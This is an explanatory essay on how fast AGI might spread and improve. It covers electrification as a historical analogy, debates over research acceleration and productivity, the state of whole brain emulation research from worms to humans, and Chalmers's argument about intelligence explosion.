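Thomas Edison's first commercial power station in New York began supplying customers in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they didn't provide half of it until about 1920. The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous in a 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*, written when economists were wondering why computers had done so little for productivity.

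A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned a long shaft under the ceiling. Belts ran from the shaft to the machines. Long shafts wasted power, so builders made factories several floors high and placed machines where the shaft could reach them. The first owners to switch to electricity often replaced the steam engine with one big motor and kept the shafts and belts. They saved some fuel, but the work went on much as before.

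The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own small motor. Factories could then arrange machines in the order of the work and spread out over a single floor with better light, and one broken shaft no longer stopped a whole room. But an owner with a sound old building had little reason to abandon it, and managers, architects and electricians had to work out the new layouts by trial and error. Productivity in American manufacturing didn't surge until the 1920s, when it grew by about 5% a year.

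A law firm that gives every lawyer a chatbot and changes nothing else resembles the factory owner who replaced the steam engine but kept the belts. The factory example is good evidence that putting a new machine into an old arrangement brings little benefit, and that finding a better arrangement may take decades. It is much weaker evidence that AI will need 40 years, because factories had to wait for power stations, cables, cheaper electricity and their old buildings to wear out, while every connected office can use a new AI model on the day it is released. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that access is now almost instant, but think this has made diffusion only slightly faster, because habits and organisations still change as slowly as before.

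An AGI could also do much of the work of studying a factory, drawing a better floor plan and teaching the staff to use it, all of which people had to do when factories adopted electric motors. David's account partly supports the fast view, because fast-growing industries that were building new plants adopted the new layouts first.

### Could AGI do its own adopting?

Second Thoughts points out that firms had to reorganize work around earlier machines, whereas AI might adapt to existing jobs. An AGI could read a company's old emails, move its records into a new system and ask a colleague when something was unclear. Its users would need little training, because they would talk to it as they talk to each other. Firms are used to taking on workers who adapt in this way. American employers hire about five million people in an ordinary month without redesigning their workplaces for each one.

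Copies could also shorten the time it takes to learn from use. If one copy worked in each of a thousand hospitals for a month, together they would gather more than 80 years of experience, and every later copy could start with all of it. Privacy law and commercial secrecy would limit this sharing, and extra copies would not help much in learning about harms that take years to appear. But most of what a new employee has to learn about an office shows up within weeks.

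The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the whole dispute depends on whether AI will be able to do everything a person can. If so, it can also manage other AIs, and companies can train it by paying people to record themselves at work. The joint statement supports this reading, since both groups accept that strong AGI would be better than people at switching to new tasks. The conclusion follows if AI learns every part of a job, including the work of adopting AI. But the argument leaves out tasks that people may reserve for themselves by law or by choice, and the years when AI can do most of a job but not all of it.

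Narayanan's main evidence about those years comes from programming, where AI has spread fastest. In a July 2026 interview with Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, he divides the work into three layers of about equal size: deciding what to build, writing and fixing the code, and delivering it. Delivery includes checking the code, installing it for a customer and answering for it if it fails. AI now writes most of the code, yet the number of employed software engineers is still growing. If the middle layer took no time, an engineer could finish only 50% more projects. In practice, Narayanan says, the other two layers have expanded to fill the time saved.

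The interviewer, Yascha Mounk, replied that this may only reflect how young the technology is. Within three, five or ten years, AI might learn to choose worthwhile problems and to test code against a company's needs. Old companies may insist on having a person to blame, but new ones could organise themselves around AI from the start. Narayanan called this a key point of disagreement with his critics, some of whom agree with him about the speed of the change but expect it to be larger in the end.

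New firms could shorten adoption from decades to years. If firms run mostly by AI began with 1% of an industry's sales and doubled their share every year, they would have more than half of the market in the sixth year, even if established companies changed nothing. Very few firms have grown so fast for so long, but most of them had to hire, train and manage more people as they expanded.

This route is open only where newcomers may compete. In most American states only lawyers can own a law firm. Nobody can start a rival air traffic control service, and a new drug company has to run the same trials as an old one. Rules can change, as taxi laws did when Uber ignored them, and a country with looser rules could pull ahead and put pressure on the others. The reply therefore works well for advertising, accounting software and online shops, but poorly for the safety-critical uses that Narayanan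 and Kapoor emphasise, where the firm that moves fastest may also be the first to cause a disaster.

### A century of progress in a few years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought argue that AI able to do research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. They ask readers to imagine the inventions and upheavals of the last hundred years arriving in ten.

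The number of human researchers grows by less than 5% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the amount of thinking AI can do grows about 25-fold a year, because companies keep adding chips and each chip runs better software. AI's share of research is small at first, so total research effort barely changes. Once AI does as much research as people do, the total starts to grow at close to AI's own rate. Even if AI then slowed to fivefold growth a year, total research effort would be 2, 6, 26 and 126 times the human effort in four successive years. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that ideas get harder to find and that experiments take time, but they expect an increase this large to outweigh both.

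Narayanan and Kapoor's July 2025 essay *Could AI slow science?* directly challenges hopes of this kind. It concerns what they call the "production-progress paradox", in which science produces more and more work without a matching gain in knowledge. Their guide makes a similar point about competition. If scientists competing for the same grants and journals all use AI to write more papers, each has to write more just to keep up. Second Thoughts suggests another reason for doubt, that the world may already have enough brilliant scientists to find most of the ideas that are ready to be found.

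The criticism weakens the claim that more effort brings more progress, which MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument depends on most. But it applies mainly to a system that rewards people for publishing. A company with a million artificial chemists would have no reason to count their papers if it could count working batteries. What the extra effort achieves should then depend on how quickly and cheaply someone can tell good results from bad ones. The events of 2026 offer a test of this, because AI became very good at research in some fields well before others.

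### Mathematics and everything else in 2026

Mathematics changed within months. thezvi's *AI #189* reports that OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in October, using an average of about three hours of computing on each. In September the company had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations for flowing liquids and gases. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Anthropic's Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution on November 20, the day Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

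That proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which software can check every logical step. Independent mathematicians had run it through several checkers by the next day. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* explains that such checking speeds up discovery because an AI can produce thousands of flawed arguments with little harm if software rejects them. People may not understand the surviving proof for some time. Alpöge admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out. So even in mathematics, AI made a discovery faster than people could learn to use it.

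Mathematics needs no laboratory, but most other fields do, and their tests are slower.

| Field | What tests an idea | How long a test takes | Where the delay lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Proof-checking software | Minutes to hours | Understanding the result |
| Software | Automatic tests, then customers | Seconds, then months | Deciding what to build and answering for it |
| Protein design | Making the molecule and measuring it | Days to weeks | Laboratory work, then trials if it is a medicine |
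| Robotics | Attempts with real objects | Minutes, but years for rare accidents | Reliability and building the machines |
| Medicine | Trials on patients | Years | Recruiting patients, waiting and getting approval |

Protein research comes closest to mathematics among the physical fields. DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict protein shapes by training on a large public collection of shapes that laboratories had measured over decades. By 2020, many of its predictions were about as accurate as an experiment. Designing a new protein is harder by computer alone. A program can propose thousands of molecules overnight, but a laboratory has to make them and see which ones attach to their target. Laboratories can test many designs at once, so the delay is modest unless the protein is meant for patients, in which case it is long.

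Vaccines show how little of the time in medicine goes on design. Moderna settled the design of its Covid vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. Designing it instantly would have saved only two days. Vaccines had usually taken many years, and this one took eleven months because governments paid for factories before they knew the trial results and companies overlapped stages of testing that they normally run one after another. Much of the usual wait is therefore a choice about money and risk, which people can change when they want something badly enough.

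AI could also help medicine without speeding up trials. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If better design cut that to eight in ten, the same number of trials would produce twice as many medicines. Drugs that enter trials now would take most of a decade to reach patients, so the lack of a surge in new medicines in 2026 is poor evidence that AI has failed to help.

Robots must learn in the physical world, which can't be sped up, and their mistakes may break things. On the five benchmarks that Playground followed, the best systems were reliable on less than half of the tasks. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published in November, the researchers Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo gave their predictions for 2027. Erdil expects AI to control robots that do simple jobs such as folding laundry at roughly human speed, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence.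 Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he gives a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts that chance above 50%.

These fields fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account of what slows progress, since the speed of progress depended more on how easily ideas could be tested than on how hard the thinking was. Mathematicians had been unable to settle the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, while many people can fold a shirt. But mathematics is also evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, because an AI reached the front of a demanding science largely in the laboratory, without years of feedback from customers. It is unclear how far that skill transfers to other work. Understanding AI suggests that models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. If mathematical skill does transfer to AI research, where many ideas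 can also be tested quickly, the fast view could prove right without progress depending on hospitals and factories until late in the process.

### Why many users can coexist with ordinary growth

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that having access to a tool, or trying it once, is very different from changing how one works. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, which people often cite as proof that AI is spreading faster than any earlier technology, but it took roughly another year to reach 200 million. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of users turned to them on a given day. The American Medical Association reported that most doctors used AI, but this included dictating notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis had risen from 11% to 12% in a year. These figures are from 2023 to 2025 and use has grown since, but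 the distinction still holds.

A short calculation connects use with output. The rise in productivity is roughly

share of working hours spent with AI × gain in output during those hours.

In August 2024 about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but only for 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. According to Narayanan's slides, this raised labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%, which implies that people were 25% more productive in the hours when they used AI. If they used it for half of their hours with the same gain, productivity would rise by 12.5%. Spread over ten years, that one-time rise would add about 1.2% a year, a large change for a rich country. Explosive growth of 30% a year would need more than twice the full 12.5% every year, and AI that merely assists people is very unlikely to provide that.

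The American growth figures for 2026 look ordinary, even though AI had just solved problems that mathematicians had worked on for a century. Output grew by 2.6%, according to banks that published their forecasts for 2027 in December. Growth in output is approximately growth in hours worked plus growth in output per hour. So unless total hours worked fell, productivity rose by no more than about 2.6%, close to the average of 2.3% that Jones and Tonetti found for private business since 1950.

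Some of the gap arises because firms don't turn the time AI saves into extra output. An engineer may spend the saved time on meetings and checks, as Narayanan describes. Lawyers on both sides of a case may use it to write longer documents, which leaves their clients no better off. Firms also spend money and staff time learning to use AI before they see the benefit, so their measured productivity can stall or fall even while they are making progress.

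Computers showed a similar delay. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity began growing faster around 1995, after firms had spent years reorganising around computers and networks, and growth slowed again about a decade later. A flat productivity figure in 2026 is therefore consistent with AI having either little effect or a delayed one, but it is evidence against the prediction that the effect would arrive along with the ability.

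Employment figures are just as hard to interpret. The number of software jobs has kept growing, contrary to the simple prediction that engineers would become unnecessary once AI could write the code. But customers want more software when it is cheaper, so an occupation can grow while AI takes over more of its tasks, until AI can do the remaining ones too. The joint statement's two camps would expect much the same employment figures up to that point. A better early sign would be new companies with very few employees taking customers from large ones, because that would show that AI had taken over decisions and delivery as well as the work in between.

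## How a brain would be copied into a computer, and how far the work has come

An emulated brain could avoid some of the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, because it would start with an experienced person's knowledge. But by December 2026 nobody had made a faithful copy of even a worm's brain.

### Copying without understanding

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) is the best-known plan, a roadmap that grew out of a workshop at Oxford University. Its main idea is that engineers could copy a brain without understanding how it thinks. They would need a list of the brain's parts, a record of how the parts connect, and the rules for how each part changes from moment to moment. If all of these were right, the copy should have memory, speech and a sense of humour.

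Programmers already do something similar with old computers. A program that emulates a 1980s games console copies what its processor and memory do, so it can run games the programmer has never seen. It doesn't model the electrons in the chips, because that detail makes no difference to the game. Sandberg and Bostrom use "scale separation" for cases where small details can safely be left out. Physicists can predict how a laser beam behaves without following every atom, but they can't ignore the small details of turbulent water, because tiny swirls soon alter the large ones. If brains were like turbulent water at every scale, emulation would not be feasible.

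Sandberg and Bostrom accept that the work needs some understanding of the brain, because scientists have to know which details to record and how to tell whether a copy is working. The copy must also produce the right behaviour by reproducing the brain's internal processes. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) compares an emulation with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the writer very well, but if asked about a childhood holiday that the diary left out, it would probably invent one. An emulation would either remember the holiday or report that it couldn't.

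The roadmap distinguishes a generic human emulation, which would behave and learn as people do without copying anyone in particular, from an individual one, which would keep most of one person's memories and skills. Only an individual emulation would let a firm copy its best accountant. Maximilian Schons, who led the 2025 project, writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that he expects the first emulations to be generic because scientists will have to combine data from many brains.

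Emulating a brain involves three kinds of work. Scanning records its structure. Functionalization finds the rules by which neurons respond and change. Simulation uses the structure and rules to calculate what the brain does next.

### Scanning a brain

A detailed scan requires a dead brain. Technicians soak it in chemicals that hold the cells in place and then cut it up, so they have only one chance with each brain. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide, roughly a thousandth of the width of a hair. Scientists need images with a resolution of about 15 nanometres to follow these fibres and find the synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to each other.

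Nearly all existing wiring maps come from electron microscopes, which can easily show details of this size. The tissue has to be extremely thin, so machines cut it into slices about 30 nanometres thick. Software then lines up the images and traces each neuron from slice to slice.

Expansion microscopy makes the tissue larger instead. An ordinary light microscope can't separate two points less than about 200 nanometres apart. Researchers soak the tissue in a gel similar to the absorbent material in nappies. The gel can swell to 20 times its original size in every direction, stretching the tissue with it, so that points 10 nanometres apart end up 200 nanometres apart. A whole human brain would swell to nearly 10,000 litres, so a laboratory would have to work on it in pieces.

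Imaging a human brain with either method would take an enormous number of microscopes. Schons cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, that 20 electron microscopes could image a mouse brain in about five years, or 100 machine-years. A human brain is roughly 2,700 times as large, so it would take about 270,000 machine-years. In one of the most detailed demonstrations of expansion microscopy, a standard microscope imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours. At that speed, a human brain would take about 900,000 machine-years. Some newer light microscopes collect images 56 times as fast, but not yet in enough detail to trace every neuron. If engineers could combine that speed with the best tissue preparation, the total would fall to about 16,000 machine-years.

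| Method | Machine-years for a human brain | Assumed price of a machine | Cost of the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy | 270,000 | $2 million | $130 billion |
| Expansion, standard microscopes | 900,000 | $300,000 | $70 billion |
| Expansion, fast microscopes | 16,000 | $250,000 | $1 billion |

The last column assumes that each machine works for four years, so 4,000 fast microscopes could scan one brain in that time. The column leaves out staff, chemicals, data storage and tracing. Expansion microscopy looks much cheaper in the long run, but only with a combination of equipment and chemistry that nobody has yet made work.

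Expansion microscopy can also show some of the brain's chemistry. Electron microscopes show only shapes, in grey, but two synapses that look the same may contain different receptors and respond differently to the same signal. In expanded tissue, fluorescent dyes can light up chosen proteins, though each extra round of dyeing requires another round of imaging. Nobody knows yet which proteins an emulation would need, and a team that didn't dye an important one might find out only after destroying the brain.

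Tracing has usually cost more than imaging. Tracing software sometimes splits one neuron into pieces or joins two, and people have to correct the errors. Schons reports that this takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and can take 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron. The Wellcome Trust estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and correcting the tracing another $7–21 billion. In 2025 Google released PATHFINDER, a program that reduces the human work about 80-fold. If it did as well on a whole mouse brain, corrections would cost roughly $90–260 million, about the same as imaging. The research organisation E11 Bio is trying to make tracing easier by giving each neuron its own combination of coloured proteins.

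With these advances, Schons estimates that the first complete mouse map would cost between $100 million and a few hundred million. Multiplying by 1,000 gives about $100 billion for the first human map and tens of billions for each later one, because the microscopes would already exist. This is much more than the lowest figure in the table because it scales up today's costs, including storage and computing.

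Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the online summary of their report, that images of a human brain would fill 1 to 1.4 zettabytes, or more than a billion terabytes. The finished wiring map would be far smaller. If a brain has 170 trillion synapses and each takes 100 bits to describe, the map would need about 2,000 terabytes, which would fit on a hundred large hard drives. Software that traced neurons as the images arrived could therefore delete nearly all of the raw data.

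### Finding the rules

A wiring map alone is not enough to simulate a brain, just as a circuit diagram is not enough to simulate a circuit if nobody knows what the components do. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that a map gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not how strong each synapse is, how long a signal takes to cross it, or how easily the receiving neuron fires.

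Scientists know the rules for the next few milliseconds fairly well. A neuron adds up the signals it receives, and when its voltage reaches a threshold it fires, sending a pulse to other neurons. The simplest useful model is

τ × d*V*/d*t* = −*V* + *RI*,

where *V* is the voltage above its resting level, *I* is the incoming current, *R* is the neuron's electrical resistance and τ is the time over which the voltage leaks away. Suppose that τ is 20 milliseconds, the threshold is 10 millivolts, and a steady input would eventually raise the voltage by 20 millivolts. The neuron fires after 20 × ln 2, or about 14 milliseconds, and then starts again from rest. More detailed equations describe how charged particles pass through the cell's membrane, and biologists have tested them since the 1950s.

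The rules for learning are much less certain. A synapse can become stronger or weaker for a second or so after a burst of signals. Over minutes and hours, longer-lasting changes in strength store memories. Over days and weeks, neurons grow new connections and lose old ones. The slower changes depend on more of the cell's chemistry, including which genes are active and which proteins it makes.

Biologists have rules for how synapses change during learning. These rules fit laboratory experiments in which neurons are stimulated in fixed patterns, but nobody knows whether they also fit the ordinary activity of a brain. Testing this would mean following the same synapses for days in a living animal, at a level of detail that so far requires cutting up the brain. Researchers could instead grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them in different ways, and destroy some at set times to measure what had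 changed. Nobody knows how many measurements they would need, but if each cost $100, a million would cost $100 million and a hundred million would cost $10 billion.

Recordings from living brains would help but are much harder to scale up than wiring maps. A laboratory can take years to image dead tissue, whereas a recording has to capture every neuron at once without harming the animal. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore recommend collecting both kinds of data from small animals and learning to predict what a neuron does from its shape, connections and proteins. Scientists could then apply what they learned to brains too large to record. Much depends on this approach, which Schons calls speculative and surprisingly underexplored.

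### An emulation that acts and one that learns

An emulation with fixed connections would need only the fast rules. It might recognise a face, finish a sentence or answer a simple tax question, because a brain can do these things without rewiring itself. It could remember the start of a conversation only while some of its neurons stayed active. It might behave believably for seconds or minutes.

An emulation with fixed connections would be more severely impaired than a person with amnesia. Henry Molaison lost the ability to form most new lasting memories after brain surgery in 1953, but he could still improve at tracing a star while looking in a mirror, even though he didn't remember practising. The emulation couldn't improve even at that. Its owner might get some use out of it by giving it written notes and restarting it from the same state for every task, but it couldn't get to know a new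 client over several months as the original accountant could.

An emulation that learned would need the slow rules too, and the effects of mistakes in them could build up. Drugs and lack of sleep change how people learn and feel, even though they leave most of the brain's wiring unchanged. A copy with slightly wrong learning rules might therefore start out much like the original but gradually develop different moods and habits, or stop working altogether.

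Experts disagree on whether the definition of brain emulation should include learning. The minimum standard in the online summary requires nearly all of a brain's neurons, accurate wiring, different cell types and realistic timing, but doesn't mention learning. Schons argues that any viable emulation must also include changes in wiring and the effects of hormones. By Schons's count, no existing model includes all of these features.

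### How much detail to simulate

The computing power an emulation needs depends mainly on how much of each neuron's inner workings it has to include. Sandberg and Bostrom compared eleven levels of detail, from broad descriptions of thought down to quantum physics. The estimates below are for running a human brain at normal speed.

| What the computer keeps track of | Memory (terabytes) | Calculations per second |
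|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ |
| The firing of each neuron | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ |
| Voltages and currents inside each neuron | 10,000 | 10²² |
| Small molecules in each part of each neuron | 1 million | 10²⁵ |
| The position and movement of every molecule | 310 trillion | 10⁴³ |

The figure rises from 10¹⁸ to 10²² because the computer has to divide each neuron into thousands of compartments. A human brain would have about 10¹⁵ compartments. If each needs 1,000 calculations per step and there are 10,000 steps a second, the total is 10¹⁵ × 10³ × 10⁴, or 10²² calculations a second.

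In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop, most participants expected an emulation to need the level of detail in the second, third or fourth row. The most demanding of these levels needs ten million times as much computing power as the least demanding. The roadmap assumed that a dollar would buy ten times as much computing every four to six years, so the gap amounts to roughly three or four decades of progress. The level of detail also affects scanning, because a model with more detail inside each neuron needs more measurements to set up.

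More recent estimates are close to the second row. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that emulating a human brain with simple neurons would take about 10¹⁹ calculations a second and 1,000 to 3,000 terabytes of memory. They consider moving data between chips a more serious obstacle than doing the calculations. But the 1980s chips that Schons describes could already run about 2,000 simple neurons, several times as many as a worm has, so something other than computing power must explain why there is still no convincing worm emulation.

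### The worm, mapped since 1986

Fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, by Zanichelli and colleagues' estimate. Most of the research concerns five species.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Most neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | All, in about ten animals | About half |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | All, in one female and one male | Tens of thousands |
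| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished | About 80% |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain | Small samples, in patients |

Biologists published the first wiring map of the worm in 1986, after 15 years of work and at a cost of about $16,500 per neuron in today's money. The map combined parts of several animals, and biologists have since found that as many as 40% to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age. Living worms are also hard to record, because they twist and bend so much that software loses track of the neurons.

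The wiring map doesn't show all the routes that signals take. In an experiment described by Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers used light to activate individual neurons and measured the effects on others across 23,433 pairs. Signals often didn't travel as the map predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that spread outside the synapses. No worm simulation yet includes neuropeptides, the main group of these chemicals.

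BAAIWorm, which Chinese researchers published in 2024, is a computer model of a worm's brain and body. The researchers copied the shapes and connections of 136 neurons. They compared five of these with electrical recordings from real cells, then used the five to set the properties of the others. They didn't know how strong the synapses were, so a program adjusted the strengths until the model's activity resembled recordings from worms. The virtual worm has 96 muscles and moves in a zigzag towards an attractive chemical, as real worms do. This movement is better evidence of the model's accuracy than the match with the recordings, which the program was designed to produce, but it is only one behaviour.

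Another group ignored the wiring and trained neural networks on recordings of brain activity from 284 worms. The networks could predict a worm's brain activity for about 20 seconds. Predicting two minutes would require recordings from roughly 30 times as many worms. Machine learning can find patterns in brain activity, but this result suggests it will need far more data to replace the missing measurements.

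### Flies with virtual bodies

The fruit fly is the largest animal with a complete map of its brain. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the map of a female's brain into a working model with few assumptions. According to Mineault, they gave every neuron the same threshold and timing. They set the strength of each connection by multiplying its synapse count by a single number, which they found by trial and error. They also had to infer from the images whether each neuron excites or inhibits its neighbours.

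When researchers activated the model's sugar-detecting neurons, the signals passed through to neurons that control feeding. The model's predictions matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, and a similar test worked for grooming. This is the best evidence so far for the roadmap's main idea, because nobody had trained the model to feed. But Schons points out that most of the virtual brain was silent during the test. The model couldn't fly, court a mate or learn.

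In March 2026 the company Eon Systems, where Shiu is head of engineering, connected this model to a virtual body with 87 joints. In the company's video, the fly walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and then eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the brain's wiring and the body's shape came from a real fly, but the engineers mostly invented the links between them. They chose a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from brain to body, and decided by hand how strongly each should affect movement. Separate programs, trained to imitate real flies, moved the legs. The fly also had a model of the visual system, but the company admits that what the fly saw had little effect on what it did.

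Eon announced that it had "uploaded" a fly, and other scientists objected. Within weeks, Bingni Brunton's group at the University of Washington showed that a lifelike walk can be misleading. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected the wiring of a worm's 302 neurons to the body of a fly. They assigned signals from the fly's joints to the worm's sensory neurons at random, then trained a separate network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The result walked like a real fly, even though worms have no legs and a fly uses more neurons to control its legs than a worm has in its whole body. They think a randomly wired network would have done just as well as the worm's, because all the learning took place in the separate network they had added.

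The experiment shows that realistic walking is almost no evidence of a faithful copy if programmers trained the model to walk. It doesn't undermine the earlier feeding result, where the signals followed the fly's own wiring and nobody had trained the model to produce the answer. A good test of any future model would be to scramble its wiring and see whether the behaviour persists. The neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga said in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that it was unclear whether Eon's fly was any more accurate than a random network. Shiu conceded that Eon's fly was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggested calling it a digital twin.

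With better maps, researchers may have to invent fewer links between brain and body. In June 2026 *Nature* published a map of how the fly's nervous system interacts with the rest of its body, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*. In September another team published the complete wiring of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord. Innovate UK's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* reports that the map contains 166,700 neurons and 124 million synaptic connections, and that seven electron microscopes took a year to capture the images. Scientists can now follow a signal from the eyes to the nerves that move the legs.

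Within days, hobbyists had simulations built from the new map playing video games. Mineault looked at the code behind several of the demonstrations and found that most didn't show the fly's brain turning what it saw into movement. The simulated fly in one popular video could play only the one track of the game Beat Saber it had learned, and it barely used its vision. Playground.ru's *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM* describes an attempt by the programmer Alex Wormuth at something closer to real learning. Whenever the character in the game Doom was hurt, his program activated two neurons that carry punishment signals in real flies, which changed the strength of nearly 4,200 connections. Wormuth said there was no evidence yet that the fly was learning to survive longer, and an earlier version had failed a test of basic conditioning.

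### Fish, mice and people

A young zebrafish is transparent, so scientists can record activity in most of its brain through a microscope. In one experiment, they recorded more than 70,000 neurons for two hours while the fish responded to moving patterns and flashes of light, then prepared the same brain for an electron microscope to map its wiring. Having both activity and wiring from the same animal would allow a much stricter test than any of the fly models has faced. Schons expected the wiring map in 2026, but in September Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* still listed the larval zebrafish among the brains that scientists planned to map next. The recordings also captured only about one image a second, which is roughly a hundred times too slow to follow the fastest neurons.

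Existing fish models copy only part of the brain. One used the wiring of about 3,000 brainstem neurons that help hold the eyes still. It correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position in 20 other fish, which is good evidence that the wiring matters for this simple task. Another, simZFish, has a realistic body, and a robot version could hold its place in flowing water. Its makers worked out its small network from recordings of brain activity and behaviour, without a wiring map. A third model learned to predict the next images in the two-hour recording, but it doesn't include a body or the brain's wiring, and training it on other fish as well didn't help.

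The largest dense map of mouse brain tissue covers one cubic millimetre of the visual cortex. It contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses detected by software, but people have corrected only a small fraction of the tracing. Scientists also recorded the tissue's activity before cutting it up. The American government's current programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028. Researchers have also built models of small regions, including one with 50,000 neurons from a column of the visual cortex. Without a complete map, they fill in many of the connections using statistics about which types of cell tend to connect.

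In humans, the best-mapped piece of brain is also one cubic millimetre. It contains about 16,000 neurons, and people had fully checked only 104 of them when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote their report. Even without a complete map, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai ran a human-sized simulation in 2024, simulating 86 billion neurons on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics chips. It ran at 1/120 of normal speed, so five minutes of brain activity took ten hours. Schons explains that the chips spent much of that time waiting for messages from each other.

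The Fudan team copied very little from a real brain apart from the number of neurons. They guessed the wiring from an MRI scan of one of the researchers. MRI can show the main bundles of nerve fibres but not individual synapses, so the simulation would have had none of that researcher's memories, even at full speed. To make the simulation manageable, the team also gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, between a fifth and a tenth of the real number.

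## Why an emulated brain need not improve itself

Suppose engineers solve all these problems and run a faithful copy of an accountant's brain. The copy would count as AGI, because it could learn other office jobs about as well as she could. But it would be no cleverer than she was, and a better scanner wouldn't change that. By contrast, the methods used to train one AI model usually produce a more capable one within months. Emulation might therefore bring machines to human level without taking them further.

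### Chalmers's three steps

Chalmers divides the route to superintelligence into three steps. First, people build AI at human level. Second, somebody extends it into AI more intelligent than any person, which Chalmers calls AI+. Third, AI+ begins the series of ever better designers that Good described, provided that each gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in design ability.

Chalmers's main argument for the first step relies on brain emulation. He argues that the brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts interact according to laws, and that people will be able to emulate it, though perhaps not for centuries. The emulation would behave much like the original, so it would have human-level intelligence. In a later reply to critics, Chalmers guessed that by 2100 scientists would be able to simulate brain cells, their connections and how these change. He thought another century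 should be enough for any remaining details of the brain, and one more for the body and its surroundings.

Philosophers have raised several objections to this argument. Roger Penrose thinks the brain depends on quantum processes that no ordinary computer can reproduce. Chalmers answers that engineers could then build a machine that uses the same processes. John Searle objected that a perfect emulation might understand nothing. That matters a great deal for the ethics of emulation but very little here, because an emulation with no inner life could still do useful work, such as accounting. Chalmers worries most about the objection that the mind might include something non-physical that affects the brain and that no machine could copy. He sees little evidence for this but doesn't regard the matter as settled.

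Even if the argument works, it leads only to human-level AI. Getting to AI+ requires what Chalmers calls an extendible method, a way of making intelligence that is easy to improve so that it makes greater intelligence. Human reproduction is the usual way of making human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible because, as Chalmers points out, better sex doesn't produce geniuses.

Making an emulation more accurate brings it closer to the original person's ability but does not take it further. If an accountant answered 80 out of 100 difficult tax questions correctly, a crude copy of her brain might answer 50 and a better one 75. A perfect copy would answer 80 and make the same 20 mistakes. Spending another billion dollars on microscopes would not raise that score, because better scans only make the copy more like her.

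Training has no such standard. Developers can reward a model for correct answers whether or not any person could have found them, which is how AlphaZero became better at chess than any human. A company with more data, more computing power or a better learning algorithm can train again and usually get a more capable model. Training that only imitated people's writing might have a ceiling similar to emulation's, but companies stopped relying on imitation alone years ago.

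The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers replied that a small extension would be enough, since a machine slightly more intelligent than any person could take over the design work. So starting an intelligence explosion from an emulation would require only a modest improvement to it.

### Why a copied brain is hard to alter

The owner of an emulation could change any number in it, but would have difficulty knowing which ones to change, because a brain doesn't come with a list of what its synapses do. Anna Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, compares the brain to "spaghetti code", a programmers' term for software so tangled that a change in one place causes faults in another. Nothing in evolution favoured keeping memory, judgement and mood in separate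 parts that an engineer could replace.

Trained models are just as unreadable, but their makers can change the training and run it again instead of editing the models by hand. The owner of an emulated accountant can't repeat the accountant's childhood and education with improvements.

Small chemical changes can also have large and unexpected effects. Some people with Parkinson's disease become compulsive gamblers when they take drugs that imitate dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, to help them move. An engineer who adjusted an emulation's dopamine receptors to make it work harder might change its behavior in similarly unexpected ways. Salamon warns that edited brains could quickly become inhuman.

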